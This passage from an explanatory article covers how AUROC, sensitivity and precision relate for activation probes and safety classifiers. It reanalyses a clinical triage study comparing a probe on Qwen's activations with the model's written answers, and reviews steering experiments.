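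Changing the constant $b$ in the probe's formula shifts every weighted sum by the same amount. If we add 0.7 to $b$ in the ten-message example, all four hazardous messages and one harmless message score above 0.5, so sensitivity is 100%. If we instead subtract 2.5 from the original $b$, every message scores below 0.5 and sensitivity is 0%. AUROC stays at 96% because the messages' ranking by score doesn't change.

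The same holds for any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting imperfect measurements, gives a short proof. After a strictly increasing transformation, one case outscores another exactly when it did before. So recalibrating the scores can fix a detector with a badly placed threshold, but it can't improve a poor ranking.

Such shifts happen in practice. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 such comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, so a team that monitored only AUROC would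 have missed the changes in false-positive rate. The spread of the scores changed as well as their average, so these weren't pure shifts.

New data can have the same effect as a new model. *REDE* (2026) describes gene-expression tests for cancer that still ranked tumour samples above others in new patient groups, although the fixed threshold no longer separated them properly. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) used a probe to judge whether a video had shown enough to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the probe called almost every case ready at its old threshold of 0.5. Where readiness was rarer than in training, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.76, and refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap to the best possible threshold. But even the best threshold was at most 2.8 percentage points more accurate than always answering "not ready", so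 most of the improvement came from no longer calling everything ready.

### Predicting sensitivity from AUROC

An AUROC doesn't determine the sensitivity at any threshold, but it does under an assumption about the shape of the scores. The usual one comes from signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain for psychologists. Harmless and hazardous scores each follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation, and the hazardous curve lies further to the right. Let the harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the hazardous scores mean $d$ and standard deviation 1, and let $t$ be the threshold. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$, then

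$$\text{specificity} = \Phi(t), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \Phi(d-t), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Sensitivity is the fraction of hazardous scores above $t$, and specificity is the fraction of harmless scores below it. AUROC is the probability that a random hazardous score exceeds a random harmless one. The hazardous score minus the harmless one has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, because the two variances add. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, $d$ is 2 and $t$ is 0.5, which gives a sensitivity of 93% and a false-positive rate of 31%.

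Under these formulas, the triage probe's AUROC of 0.982 corresponds to $d \approx 2.97$. By our calculation, at the 0.844 specificity of the model's written answers, the threshold is $t \approx 1.01$ and the probe's sensitivity is about 97%. At a specificity of 0.99, $t \approx 2.33$ and sensitivity is about 74%. A probe with a nearly perfect AUROC could therefore miss about a quarter of the hazards if the clinic tolerated false alarms on only 1% of harmless messages.

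Real scores may not follow these curves, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal standard deviations especially doubtful. Llorente-Saguer measured AUROC and sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate for his probes and for four published detectors, so we can check the formulas against his results. We calculated the third column from the AUROC in the second.

| Detector | AUROC | Predicted sensitivity | Measured sensitivity |
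|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 44% | 30% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 55% | 58% |
| Difference of means, average of 12 models | 0.975 | 67% | 71% |
| Tuned direction, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 74% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 89% | 93% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 96% | over 99% |

Most of the detectors did slightly better than the formulas predict, but ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, did much worse. One likely cause is the mix of harmless prompts, which combined 500 everyday instructions from Alpaca with 250 alarming but safe prompts from XSTest. If a detector gives many of the alarming prompts high scores, the harmless scores have a thicker upper tail than a normal curve. That hardly affects AUROC, but it raises the threshold needed for a 1% false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer reports that the shortfall was worst against XSTest.

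*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes another detector that was less sensitive at a low false-positive rate than the formulas predict. This risk detector had an AUROC of 0.83 or 0.85, depending on which signals it used. At a 1% false-positive rate, the formulas predict a sensitivity of 16% to 20%, but it caught 12% of the harmful cases. At a 10% false-positive rate it caught 52%, close to the predicted 52% to 58%. The formulas help judge what an AUROC might mean in practice, but a team that wants to run a detector at a 1% false-positive rate has to measure its sensitivity at that rate.

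### How many of the flags are right

Someone who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real. The share of flags that are right, called precision or positive predictive value, depends on the prevalence $p$, the share of all cases that are hazardous:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

Suppose we run a probe with a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.99 on 100,000 messages, 6% of them hazardous, as in the real-world half of the triage data. It flags 4,440 of the 6,000 hazardous messages and 940 of the 94,000 harmless ones, so about 82% of its flags are right. If only 0.1% of the messages are hazardous, it flags 74 of 100 hazardous messages and 999 of 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 7% of its flags are then right, and a nurse checking them would read about 14 false alarms for every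 real hazard.

The probe's AUROC, sensitivity and specificity are identical in the two examples. Hanley and McNeil warned that AUROC measures a potential for discrimination and leaves out the real mix of patients and how serious false positives are relative to false negatives.

Conversely, precision can be misleadingly high when a test set contains unusually many harmful cases. The SingProbe detector that caught 12% of harmful cases had 97% precision at the same threshold. By the formula, about 70% of its test cases must have been harmful. If only 1% had been harmful, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would have given a precision of about 11%.

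### Comparing a probe with the model's answers

Basu and colleagues subtract an output sensitivity of 45.1% from a probe AUROC of 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points. They also draw the 45.1% as a horizontal line on their chart of the probe's AUROC by layer, as if the two metrics were directly comparable.

This subtraction can produce a gap even when there is only one detector. The probe in the ten-message example has an AUROC of 96% and a sensitivity of 50%, so its sensitivity is 46 points below its AUROC. After we add 0.7 to $b$, its AUROC is still 96% but its sensitivity is 100%, which is 4 points higher. The two measures also differ at chance, since random scores give an AUROC of 50%, while random flags give a sensitivity equal to the share of cases flagged. Hand criticizes comparisons of AUROC between detectors by saying that we don't compare one person's height with another's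 weight. The analogy fits even better when we compare an AUROC with a sensitivity.

A sound comparison gives both detectors the same task and the same measure. One way is to set the probe's threshold so that its specificity, the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged, matches that of the answers, and then compare the two sensitivities. Under the normal curves, the triage probe would catch about 97% of hazards at that threshold, compared with 45.1% for the answers. The actual figure has to be calculated from the probe's scores, with a threshold chosen on cases not used in the comparison.

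Another option is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is 50% for a detector that flags everything, for one that flags nothing and for one that flags at random. For yes-or-no answers it also has a neat connection to AUROC. Treat a flag as a score of 1 and no flag as 0, and let $s$ be sensitivity and $c$ specificity. A random hazardous case outscores a random harmless one with probability $sc$ and ties with it with probability $s(1-c)+(1-s)c$. Counting ties as half,

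$$sc + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(1-c)+(1-s)c\big] = \frac{s+c}{2}$$

A yes-or-no detector's AUROC is therefore its balanced accuracy. To compare a probe with such a detector, we first have to turn the probe's scores into flags by applying a threshold, because graded scores keep distinctions that flags discard. The ten-message probe has an AUROC of 96% but a balanced accuracy of 75% at its threshold of 0.5. Under the normal curves, a probe with an AUROC of 0.982 has a balanced accuracy of about 93% at its best threshold.

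Researchers can also compute AUROC for both the probe and the model's output, if they can get a graded score from the output. One such score is the logit margin between YES and NO. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used another, P(True), to score whether a medical answer is correct. For Gemma-2-2B on textbook-style questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.733 and P(True)'s was 0.707. On questions in a patient's wording, the probe's was 0.753 and P(True)'s was 0.659, but on questions written as clinical notes, P(True)'s was slightly higher. For the two larger models in that study, the probe and P(True) tied. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also uses AUROC for both its error probe and the model's output confidence, and reverses the sign of the confidence scores so that a higher value means an error for both.

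A model that writes free text has no single YES or NO to take a margin from. A researcher could generate 20 answers to each message and use the share that flag a hazard as the score. If only one yes-or-no answer per case is available, the normal curves offer a rougher route, since the formulas above imply

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(\text{sensitivity}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity})$$

and $d$ gives an estimated AUROC. Stanislaw and Todorov caution that this estimate is valid only if the assumptions about the curves hold, and that yes-or-no answers can't be used to test them.

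These comparisons can give very different gaps because they treat the output's threshold differently. Balanced accuracy penalises the model's answers for a badly placed threshold. Comparing AUROCs ignores the threshold, and matching specificity doesn't penalise it either, because the probe has to work at the same false-positive rate as the answers. In Villuri and colleagues' logic experiment, the model answered YES every time, so its balanced accuracy was 50% and its specificity was 0%. A probe matched to that specificity could also answer YES every time, so the two would tie. The AUROC was 0.89 for the model's logit margin and 0.96 for the probe, so most of the answers' shortfall came from the threshold and only a small part from worse ranking. A clinic that uses the written answers should care about the full shortfall, but a researcher who claims that the output has lost information about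 the hazard should report both AUROCs.

### Confidence intervals from a few hundred cases

Basu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.968 to 0.993 for the probe's AUROC, from 1,000 bootstrap resamples. In a bootstrap, the researcher repeatedly draws cases at random from the original set, with repetition allowed, and recomputes the score each time. Hanley and McNeil offer a formula instead. For an AUROC of $A$ with $n_1$ hazardous and $n_0$ harmless cases, the standard error is approximately

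$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right)+(n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

With 144 hazardous cases, 256 harmless ones and $A = 0.982$, the standard error is about 0.008 and the interval is 0.967 to 0.997. The bootstrap interval is close to this but extends further below the estimate than above it. Hanley and McNeil describe the same asymmetry, which becomes stronger as the true AUROC approaches 1. The real-world half has only 12 hazardous and 188 harmless cases, so at the same $A$ the standard error would be about 0.027, and a symmetric interval would extend past 1.

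A few hundred cases are thus enough to estimate a high AUROC fairly precisely, but they are much less informative about sensitivity at a strict threshold. With 256 harmless messages, a 1% false-positive rate allows at most two false positives, so the threshold depends on the few messages that happen to score highest. Even if a probe flagged none of the 256, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence. The test is therefore too small to show that a probe raises only one false alarm per 1,000 harmless messages.

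All these intervals describe how much the score would vary if someone drew new cases from the same source, under the same conditions. They assume that the labels are right, and they don't cover a different hospital, a different physician's writing style or a new version of the model. If one person wrote many similar cases, the cases are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger than the interval shows. If the researcher picks the best of 28 layers and then resamples only that layer's scores, the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the layer scored best partly by luck.

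Comparing a probe with a model's answers requires a confidence interval for the difference in their performance. Hanley and McNeil calculate that distinguishing an AUROC of 0.825 from one of 0.900 with 80% probability requires 176 normal and 176 abnormal cases per detector, if each detector scores different cases. A paired analysis needs fewer cases when both detectors score the same ones, as a probe and the model's answers can. The researcher resamples whole cases, recomputes the same performance measure for both detectors on each resample, and takes the interval from the differences.

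## The clinical triage study: AUROC of 98.2% beside sensitivity of 45.1%

Basu and colleagues published their triage study in March 2026 to test an assumption behind some AI safety proposals, that people who can read a model's internal state can use it to correct the model's mistakes. After comparing the probe with the models' answers, they tried four ways of making models flag the hazards they had missed, and none worked reliably. The models may have represented those hazards internally even though editing their activations didn't bring this out in their answers. But the choice of cases and the scoring method may also have made the gap between the probe and the answers look larger than it was.

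### Cases and scoring

A board-certified physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases as vignettes, which are short descriptions of a patient's situation, and specified the correct label for each in advance. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

The researchers ran Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on every case and averaged the activations over tokens at each of its 28 layers. They fitted a regularised logistic regression probe at each layer and scored it with five-fold cross-validation. AUROC exceeded 0.95 at every layer and peaked at 0.982 at layer 23 (counting from 0), where the probe's accuracy was 96.25%.

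The researchers told Qwen that it was a clinical triage assistant and that a care coordinator had shared a patient's message. Qwen had to assess whether the message contained a hazard requiring action, and then either recommend an action or offer reassurance. It answered in free text, and a program counted an answer as flagging a hazard if it contained a phrase such as "call 911", "emergency room", "call your doctor" or "same day".

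| Source | Hazardous cases | Flagged | Sensitivity | Harmless cases | Flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | 132 | 62 | 47.0% | 68 | 22 | 67.6% |
| Real messages | 12 | 3 | 25.0% | 188 | 18 | 90.4% |
| All | 144 | 65 | 45.1% | 256 | 40 | 84.4% |

### The same measure for the probe and the answers

The 53-point gap compares two different measures, but the published accuracy allows a comparison on the same ones. The calculations that follow are ours.

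An accuracy of 96.25% on 400 cases means 15 errors. If all 15 were missed hazards, the probe caught 129 of 144, or 89.6%, and raised no false alarms. If all 15 were false alarms, it caught every hazard and its specificity was 94.1%. The true figures lie in between. The answers contained 119 errors, of which 79 were missed hazards and 40 were false alarms.

| Measure | Probe at layer 23 | Answers | Difference |
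|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.3% | 26 points |
| Sensitivity | 89.6% to 100% | 45.1% | 44 to 55 points |
| Specificity | 94.1% to 100% | 84.4% | 10 to 16 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.8% to 97.1% | 64.8% | 30 to 32 points |

The probe caught at least 44 percentage points more of the hazards than the model's output did, with fewer false alarms, so the gap isn't an artefact of comparing an AUROC with a sensitivity. The original figure of 53 points happens to fall within the range for the difference in sensitivity, but subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC was not a valid way to get it.

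Choosing the best of 28 layers on the same cases inflates the probe's score only a little, because even the worst layer had an AUROC of 0.954 and an accuracy of 94.25%.

Under the normal curves described earlier, the answers separated the cases less well than the probe did, so a high threshold alone doesn't explain their low sensitivity. A detector with an AUROC of 0.982 and a sensitivity of 45.1% would have a specificity of about 0.999. It would raise less than one false alarm on the 256 harmless cases, while the answers raised 40. The same curves give the answers an AUROC of about 0.73.

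We can also rule out this explanation without the normal curves. The answers had a false-positive rate of 15.6% and a sensitivity of 45.1%, so any ROC curve that describes them must pass through that point. The curve never falls as the false-positive rate rises. To the left of the point it can be no higher than 45.1%, and to the right no higher than 100%. The area under it is therefore at most

$$0.156 \times 0.451 + 0.844 \times 1 \approx 0.914$$

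No threshold on a score with an AUROC of 0.982 can produce both the miss rate and the false alarm rate of the model's answers. Some information about the hazards was lost between the activations and the scored answers, or the probe used information that the model didn't use in its answers.

Some of the loss may be random. The researchers sampled the baseline answers at temperature 1.0, so the model drew each token at random according to its probabilities, and a second run could flag some different cases. Sampling 20 answers per case and scoring the case by the share that flag it would average out most of this noise.

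### Answers that the phrase list missed

The phrase list suits replies addressed to the patient, with phrases like "call your doctor" and "contact your provider". But in the prompt, a care coordinator had shared the message, so a natural answer is "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which matches nothing on the list. The published list includes "call doctor" and "contact prescriber" but not "contact doctor", which the prompt gave as an example of a recommended action.

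Basu and colleagues noticed that the scoring program missed third-person advice, so they rescored the answers with a refined version. Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, or 105 of the 144 hazards, which means that about 40 of the 79 answers first counted as misses did recommend urgent action. The researchers measure the gap by subtracting sensitivity from AUROC. It fell from 53 points to 25, which they still call substantial. The probe's sensitivity is between 17 and 27 points higher than Qwen's refined score.

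A more generous scoring program can also flag more harmless cases. When Basu and colleagues applied the refined version to a second model, Steerling-8B, it found 11 more hazards and raised 7 more false alarms. Sensitivity rose from 35.4% to 43.1%, and specificity fell from 69.5% to 66.8%. For Qwen's answers, the normal curves imply an AUROC of about 0.87 if specificity stayed at 84.4%, and about 0.79 if it fell to 70%. Both estimates are well above the 0.73 from the original scoring and well below the probe's 0.982.

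Phrase matching can also flag answers that don't treat the case as an emergency. "This does not sound life-threatening" contains a phrase on the emergency list, and so does a reassuring answer that ends by advising the patient to go to the emergency room if things get worse. Some of the 40 false alarms may be answers like these.

The labels and the phrases also don't match. The physicians labelled whether a message contained a hazard, while the program checked whether the answer recommended prompt medical care. For many hazards, prompt medical care isn't the obvious response. Of the 132 physician-written hazards, 21 concern privacy, 16 concern patients not taking a prescription as directed, and 10 concern reconciling medication lists. A model that advised the coordinator to stop sharing a patient's records with a relative would have recognised the hazard, but the program would have counted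 a miss.

The breakdown by category for Steerling partly fits this explanation. Steerling flagged 2 of the 16 prescription cases, none of the 10 reconciliation cases and 6 of the 21 privacy cases, but all 6 cases of suicide risk, cardiac emergency or toxicity from over-the-counter drugs. It missed all 4 overdoses in children and all 3 neurological emergencies, where the right answer would be to call for help at once. These 7 misses look like real failures to recognise a hazard or act on it.

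To settle this, physicians could read the 400 answers without knowing the labels. They would need to record whether each answer identifies the hazard and whether the action it recommends is adequate. An answer that names a dangerous drug interaction but suggests routine follow-up fails differently from one that never mentions the interaction.

### Telling the physician's cases from real messages

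The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier with no medical knowledge that flagged every physician-written case and no others would have a sensitivity of 91.7%, a specificity of 73.4% and an AUROC of about 0.83.

A later study by the same group, *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), compared 2,000 real Medicaid messages with 41 scenarios written by physicians. The real messages had a lower reading level (grade 4.6 against 5.8), were shorter (28 words on average against 39), and more often contained colloquialisms (59.1% against 19.5%). A linear probe could pick up any of these differences.

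The source of the cases also affected the answers' score. Qwen flagged 84 of the 200 physician-written cases but 21 of the 200 real messages. As originally scored, its answers were only slightly better than chance within each source, with a balanced accuracy of 57% on the physician-written cases and 58% on the real messages. Balanced accuracy on the two sources combined was 65%. Flagging the physician-written cases more often raised the combined score because more of them were hazardous.

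How much could the source have helped the probe? AUROC compares every hazardous case with every harmless one, which makes 36,864 pairs.

| Hazardous case | Harmless case | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | Real message | 67% |
| Physician-written | Physician-written | 24% |
| Real message | Real message | 6% |
| Real message | Physician-written | 2% |

A probe that only recognised the physician's writing would get the first row right and the last row wrong, and would have to guess in the middle two. At an AUROC of 0.9816, the probe put about 680 pairs in the wrong order. Suppose that all of these errors were in the second row, which has 8,976 pairs. The probe would still have ordered 92% of that row correctly. Its AUROC within the physician-written cases must therefore be at least about 0.92, and the source can't explain its whole score. (The bound is approximate, because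 cross-validation scores each fifth of the cases with a different probe.)

The published figures are much less informative about the real messages. The same reasoning guarantees only that the AUROC is at least about 0.70, and with 12 hazards, even the exact value would be very uncertain. The probe's accuracy would still have been 96.25% if it had missed all 12 hazards and made three errors elsewhere.

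Hazards in real messages may be hard to detect. In the later study, Basu and colleagues tested three large commercial language models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), several classifiers trained on patient messages, and many combinations of these. None reached 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity together, and the best-balanced single tool had 59.4% sensitivity and 59.2% specificity. Disagreement over the labels was probably not the main obstacle, since three physicians labelled each message independently and largely agreed on whether it contained a hazard. None of these tools was a probe on activations, so a probe might do better. But an AUROC of 98.2% on a set in which over 90% of the hazards were physician-written is weak evidence that it would.

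The researchers could answer part of this question without rerunning the model, by calculating the probe's AUROC separately for each source. A harder test would be to fit the probe on the physician's cases and score it on real messages. The later study's test set has 165 hazardous messages, which would give a far more precise result than 12 would.

### A high score at the first layer

The probe already had an AUROC of 0.9635 at layer 0, with 18 errors, compared with 0.9816 and 15 errors at layer 23. So nearly all of the probe's performance was available before most of the model's computation.

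An average over tokens at such an early layer is close to a bag of words. If layer 0 refers to the token vectors before any attention, the average contains no information about word order. A probe on that average can add points for "warfarin" and more for "ibuprofen", and the total might exceed the threshold for a patient who takes both, even if the probe has no information about how the drugs interact. It would give the same score to a message that used the same words to say the patient had stopped one drug before starting the other.

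Basu and colleagues describe the probe's result as near-perfect internal knowledge. Given the score at layer 0, it is equally plausible that the probe detects differences in wording between the hazardous and harmless cases in this collection, which the activations preserve. The probe at layer 23 might still rely on something more sophisticated, but its improvement over layer 0 is small, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is 0.968, just above the score at layer 0.

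Three of the checks described earlier would help here. The simplest is to fit a word-count classifier on the same five folds. Another is to hold out one of the 18 hazard categories at a time and test whether a probe trained on drug interactions and overdoses detects a metabolic emergency. The most informative would use matched pairs that differ in one medical fact, such as the same question about ibuprofen from a patient who is 30 weeks pregnant and from one who gave birth a year ago.

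The triage probe uses an average over all the input tokens, but the model starts its answer from the activation at the last position. The probe could therefore detect hazard information that is missing at that position. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a probe on a Qwen model separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly at the patient's description but did no better than chance at the token where the model chose its answer. Fitting the triage probe on the last token before the answer would show whether the hazard is still decodable there.

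### Four attempts to correct the misses

Each of the four methods changes numbers inside the model while it writes its answer. The researchers then counted how many missed hazards the model now flagged and how many flagged hazards it now missed. The second count matters as much as the first because any disturbance will change some answers.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards now flagged | Flagged hazards now missed |
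|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features, layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector from missed to detected cases, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: the same, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector from missed to detected cases, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
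| Qwen: the same, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model. One of its layers computes a number between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 named medical concepts, and later steps use those numbers to predict the next token. The researchers picked the 20 concepts whose values differed most between detected and missed cases, and replaced those values with ones of their own choosing. They ran this experiment on the physician-written cases.

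The result the researchers list as best came from switching off the hazard concepts by setting them to 0, which should make a model notice fewer hazards. Steerling flagged 17 hazards that it had previously missed and missed 25 that it had previously flagged. Setting random concepts to 0 produced slightly more changes of both kinds, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.84). Raising the hazard concepts to values typical of strongly activated detected cases corrected 19 misses and lost 24 detections.

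Basu and colleagues explain this by saying that the bottleneck contributes little to the output. Over 99.9% of the concept values were below 0.01, and the steered concepts averaged 0.053 in detected cases and 0.051 in missed ones. Most of the information would then bypass the concepts. But setting 20 concepts to zero reversed the outcome for 42 of 132 hazards, which is odd if the concepts matter so little. The reversals may simply reflect unstable answers from Steerling. Adding a patient's race or ethnicity to the same vignettes raised the number of hazards it flagged from 47 to 59, 64 or 49, depending on the group.

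The decoding settings could also cause reversals. The baseline answers came from random sampling, while the steered answers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. Some answers would change between those settings even without steering. An unsteered run with greedy decoding would be the right baseline.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each of these vectors, called features, corresponds to a recognisable concept. Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Qwen's activations, and 3,695 of the features were significantly associated with hazardous cases. Setting the features most associated with hazards to their average value in detected cases, or to twice that value, changed none of Qwen's outputs.

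Nearly a quarter of all features were associated with hazards, but some of these associations may reflect who wrote the case rather than the hazard itself. Most hazardous cases came from the physician and most harmless ones from patients, so a feature for colloquial spelling or long sentences would also be associated with hazards.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, since information in the residual stream can bypass any single layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, which reports that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of the seven major open models studied. The vectors added at layers 22 and 23 did change Qwen's answers, which is also compatible with compensation, because fewer layers remain to counteract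 them.

Still, compensation would usually be incomplete, so the researchers should first check for simpler causes of an exact zero. The change at layer 14 may have been tiny, or a bug may have kept it from reaching the model. The researchers could measure how far the activations moved at layer 14 and how much of that movement remained at layer 27. If the logits are identical to the last decimal place, the intervention never took effect. Basu and colleagues also note that no pre-trained autoencoder was available for this model, and that one trained on more text might isolate hazard features better.

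**A vector from missed to detected cases.** The last two methods are nearly the same experiment. Both take the mean activation of the detected hazards, subtract that of the missed ones and scale the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{detected}} - \bar h_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{detected}} - \bar h_{\text{missed}} \rVert}$$

Basu and colleagues then add $\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength, to the activations while Qwen generates text. They call this activation patching at layer 22 and truthfulness separator vector steering at layer 23. At strength 5, the net gain was 11 hazards at layer 22 and 10 at layer 23.

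At strength 1, the vector corrected as many hazards as it lost, and so did a random vector. This suggests that any small disturbance, or the change in decoding, reverses the outcome for about 10 to 14 of the 144 hazards, with no net effect. At strength 5, the direction seemed to matter, because a random vector lost six more hazards than it corrected. The best result came at strength 10, with 19 corrections and 4 losses, which by our arithmetic raises Qwen's sensitivity from 45.1% to 55.6%. That result has no control because the researchers ran out of their four-hour GPU budget before they could test a random vector at the same strength.

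These counts also leave out the harmless cases. If the vector makes Qwen recommend urgent care more readily whatever the message, Qwen will flag more hazards but also more harmless messages. We need the specificity of the steered answers to know whether Qwen got better at triage or just more cautious.

The steering vector is the difference between the hazards that the scoring program counted as detected and those it counted as missed, so the program's errors also affect the vector. About half of the "missed" answers had recommended urgent action in words the program didn't recognise. The vector may therefore point partly from "contact the patient's provider" towards "call your doctor", and some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording. Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring errors don't bias the estimated effect of steering because they affect the baseline and steered answers equally,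 but this doesn't account for errors in the vector itself.

This also affects the claim that the model "knows that it knows", which the researchers base on the vector's ability to separate detected from missed hazards (AUROC 0.814). If the program mostly recognised answers to acute emergencies, the vector could score well by separating heart attacks from privacy complaints, which requires no information about whether the model will act. The researchers could check this by recomputing the vector from physicians' judgements of the answers and testing it on hazards left out of the averages.

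Before adding the vector at layer 22, Basu and colleagues looked for signs of the hazard in Qwen's token predictions using the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the activations of earlier layers. Tokens such as "911", "emergency" and "ambulance" never ranked near the top. Even for detected hazards, their mean rank at the last layer was 13,380 out of 152,064. Yet the activations of detected and missed cases differed by 1.39 standard deviations at layer 22. They conclude that the model handles hazards through distributed representations instead of token predictions.

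The low ranks have another possible explanation. The unembedding matrix only predicts the next token, and an answer rarely begins with "911" or "ambulance". It might begin with "Based on the message". When an answer does contain "call 911", the model must have given "911" a reasonable probability when it wrote that token. Repeating the measurement at that point, or asking for a yes-or-no verdict and measuring the difference between the two logits, would be a fairer test of whether hazard information reaches the readout.

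Basu and colleagues give another reason why steering failed to correct 60 of the 79 missed hazards. The vector between missed and detected cases was about 60° from the direction between hazardous and harmless ones, so it captured only part of what distinguishes a correct answer from an incorrect one. They think the model's decision may depend on several factors that no single vector can represent, and they suggest steering at several layers at once or training the model to report hazards.

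They acknowledge that their evidence is limited to two models, one task and 400 cases, and to methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Their main practical recommendation is that regulators ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors, rather than infer this from access to the model's internals. That advice holds whether the gap is 53 points or 17, because the best of the four methods still left most of the scored misses uncorrected.

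## How information in the activations fails to reach the answer

The triage model answered in free text, so it is hard to tell where the information about hazards was lost between the activations and the written answer. With a yes-or-no question, that path is short enough to measure at every step. Villuri and colleagues did this in the logic experiment described earlier, in which Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions. They traced most of the failure to one misplaced threshold. They also make the much larger claim that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output logits.

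### From activation to margin to answer

If a model may answer only YES or NO and always picks the word with the higher logit, the sign of its logit margin decides the answer. With $u$ short for $u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}$ from the earlier formula and $h$ for the final activation,

$$m = u \cdot h, \qquad \text{answer} = \operatorname{sign}(m)$$

so a positive margin means YES and a negative one means NO.

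Each step maps some different inputs to the same output. Many activations share one margin, because the margin depends only on how far an activation extends along $u$. The answer keeps only the margin's sign, so margins of 0.1 and 9 both become YES. Neither step receives the original message, so neither can restore information that an earlier step dropped. The margin is at least as useful as the answer for predicting whether a message is hazardous, because we can compute the answer from the margin. For the same reason, the activation is at least as useful as the margin.

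This guarantee applies to the best possible predictor, and a probe fitted on a few hundred cases can perform worse. It also applies to the final activation, while most probes read an earlier layer. Attention in later layers can bring information from other tokens to the answering position, so a probe at layer 10 may miss information present at layer 25.

Models normally lose information between their activations and their answers. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models that take both images and text whether a picture contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe on the activations identified the object's colour, out of eight, with 85% accuracy. Accuracy from the "yes" and "no" logits alone was 14%, compared with about 12% for guessing. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't have to convey a colour, and a gap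 between probe and answer is a failure only if the question asked for the property that the probe identifies.

The same kind of probe recovered the colour with 84% accuracy from a few dozen of the model's highest logits. Information that doesn't show up in the YES–NO margin can therefore still be present in the probabilities of other words.

### Telling three failures apart

When a model answers YES to every question, its answers contain no information about the property being tested. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible causes by measuring the AUROC of both the margin and a probe.

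| What went wrong | Probe AUROC | Margin AUROC | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The margin ranks cases well, but every margin is on the same side of zero | High | High | A different threshold |
| The activations separate the cases, but not along $u$ | High | Near 0.5 | Access to the activations |
| No linear probe can find the property | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither of these |

For example, suppose two hazardous messages have margins of 6 and 5, and two harmless ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model answers YES to all four, but moving the threshold from 0 to 4 would make every answer right. If the hazardous messages had margins of 6 and 2 and the harmless ones 5 and 3, no threshold would separate them. Their activations might still differ along another direction, which a linear probe could find. If no linear probe finds one, the activations may not encode which messages are hazardous,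 or may encode it nonlinearly.

Real failures can combine these causes, so it helps to measure how much each one contributes.

### How much one threshold repairs

The logic trials used 600 sets of premises, built from 30 logical structures and 20 topics. Each set had one valid and one invalid conclusion, which differed by a single edit such as a negation or a swapped name. The researchers chose the probe's layer using only the training structures, and the probe's AUROC on unseen structures was 0.964.

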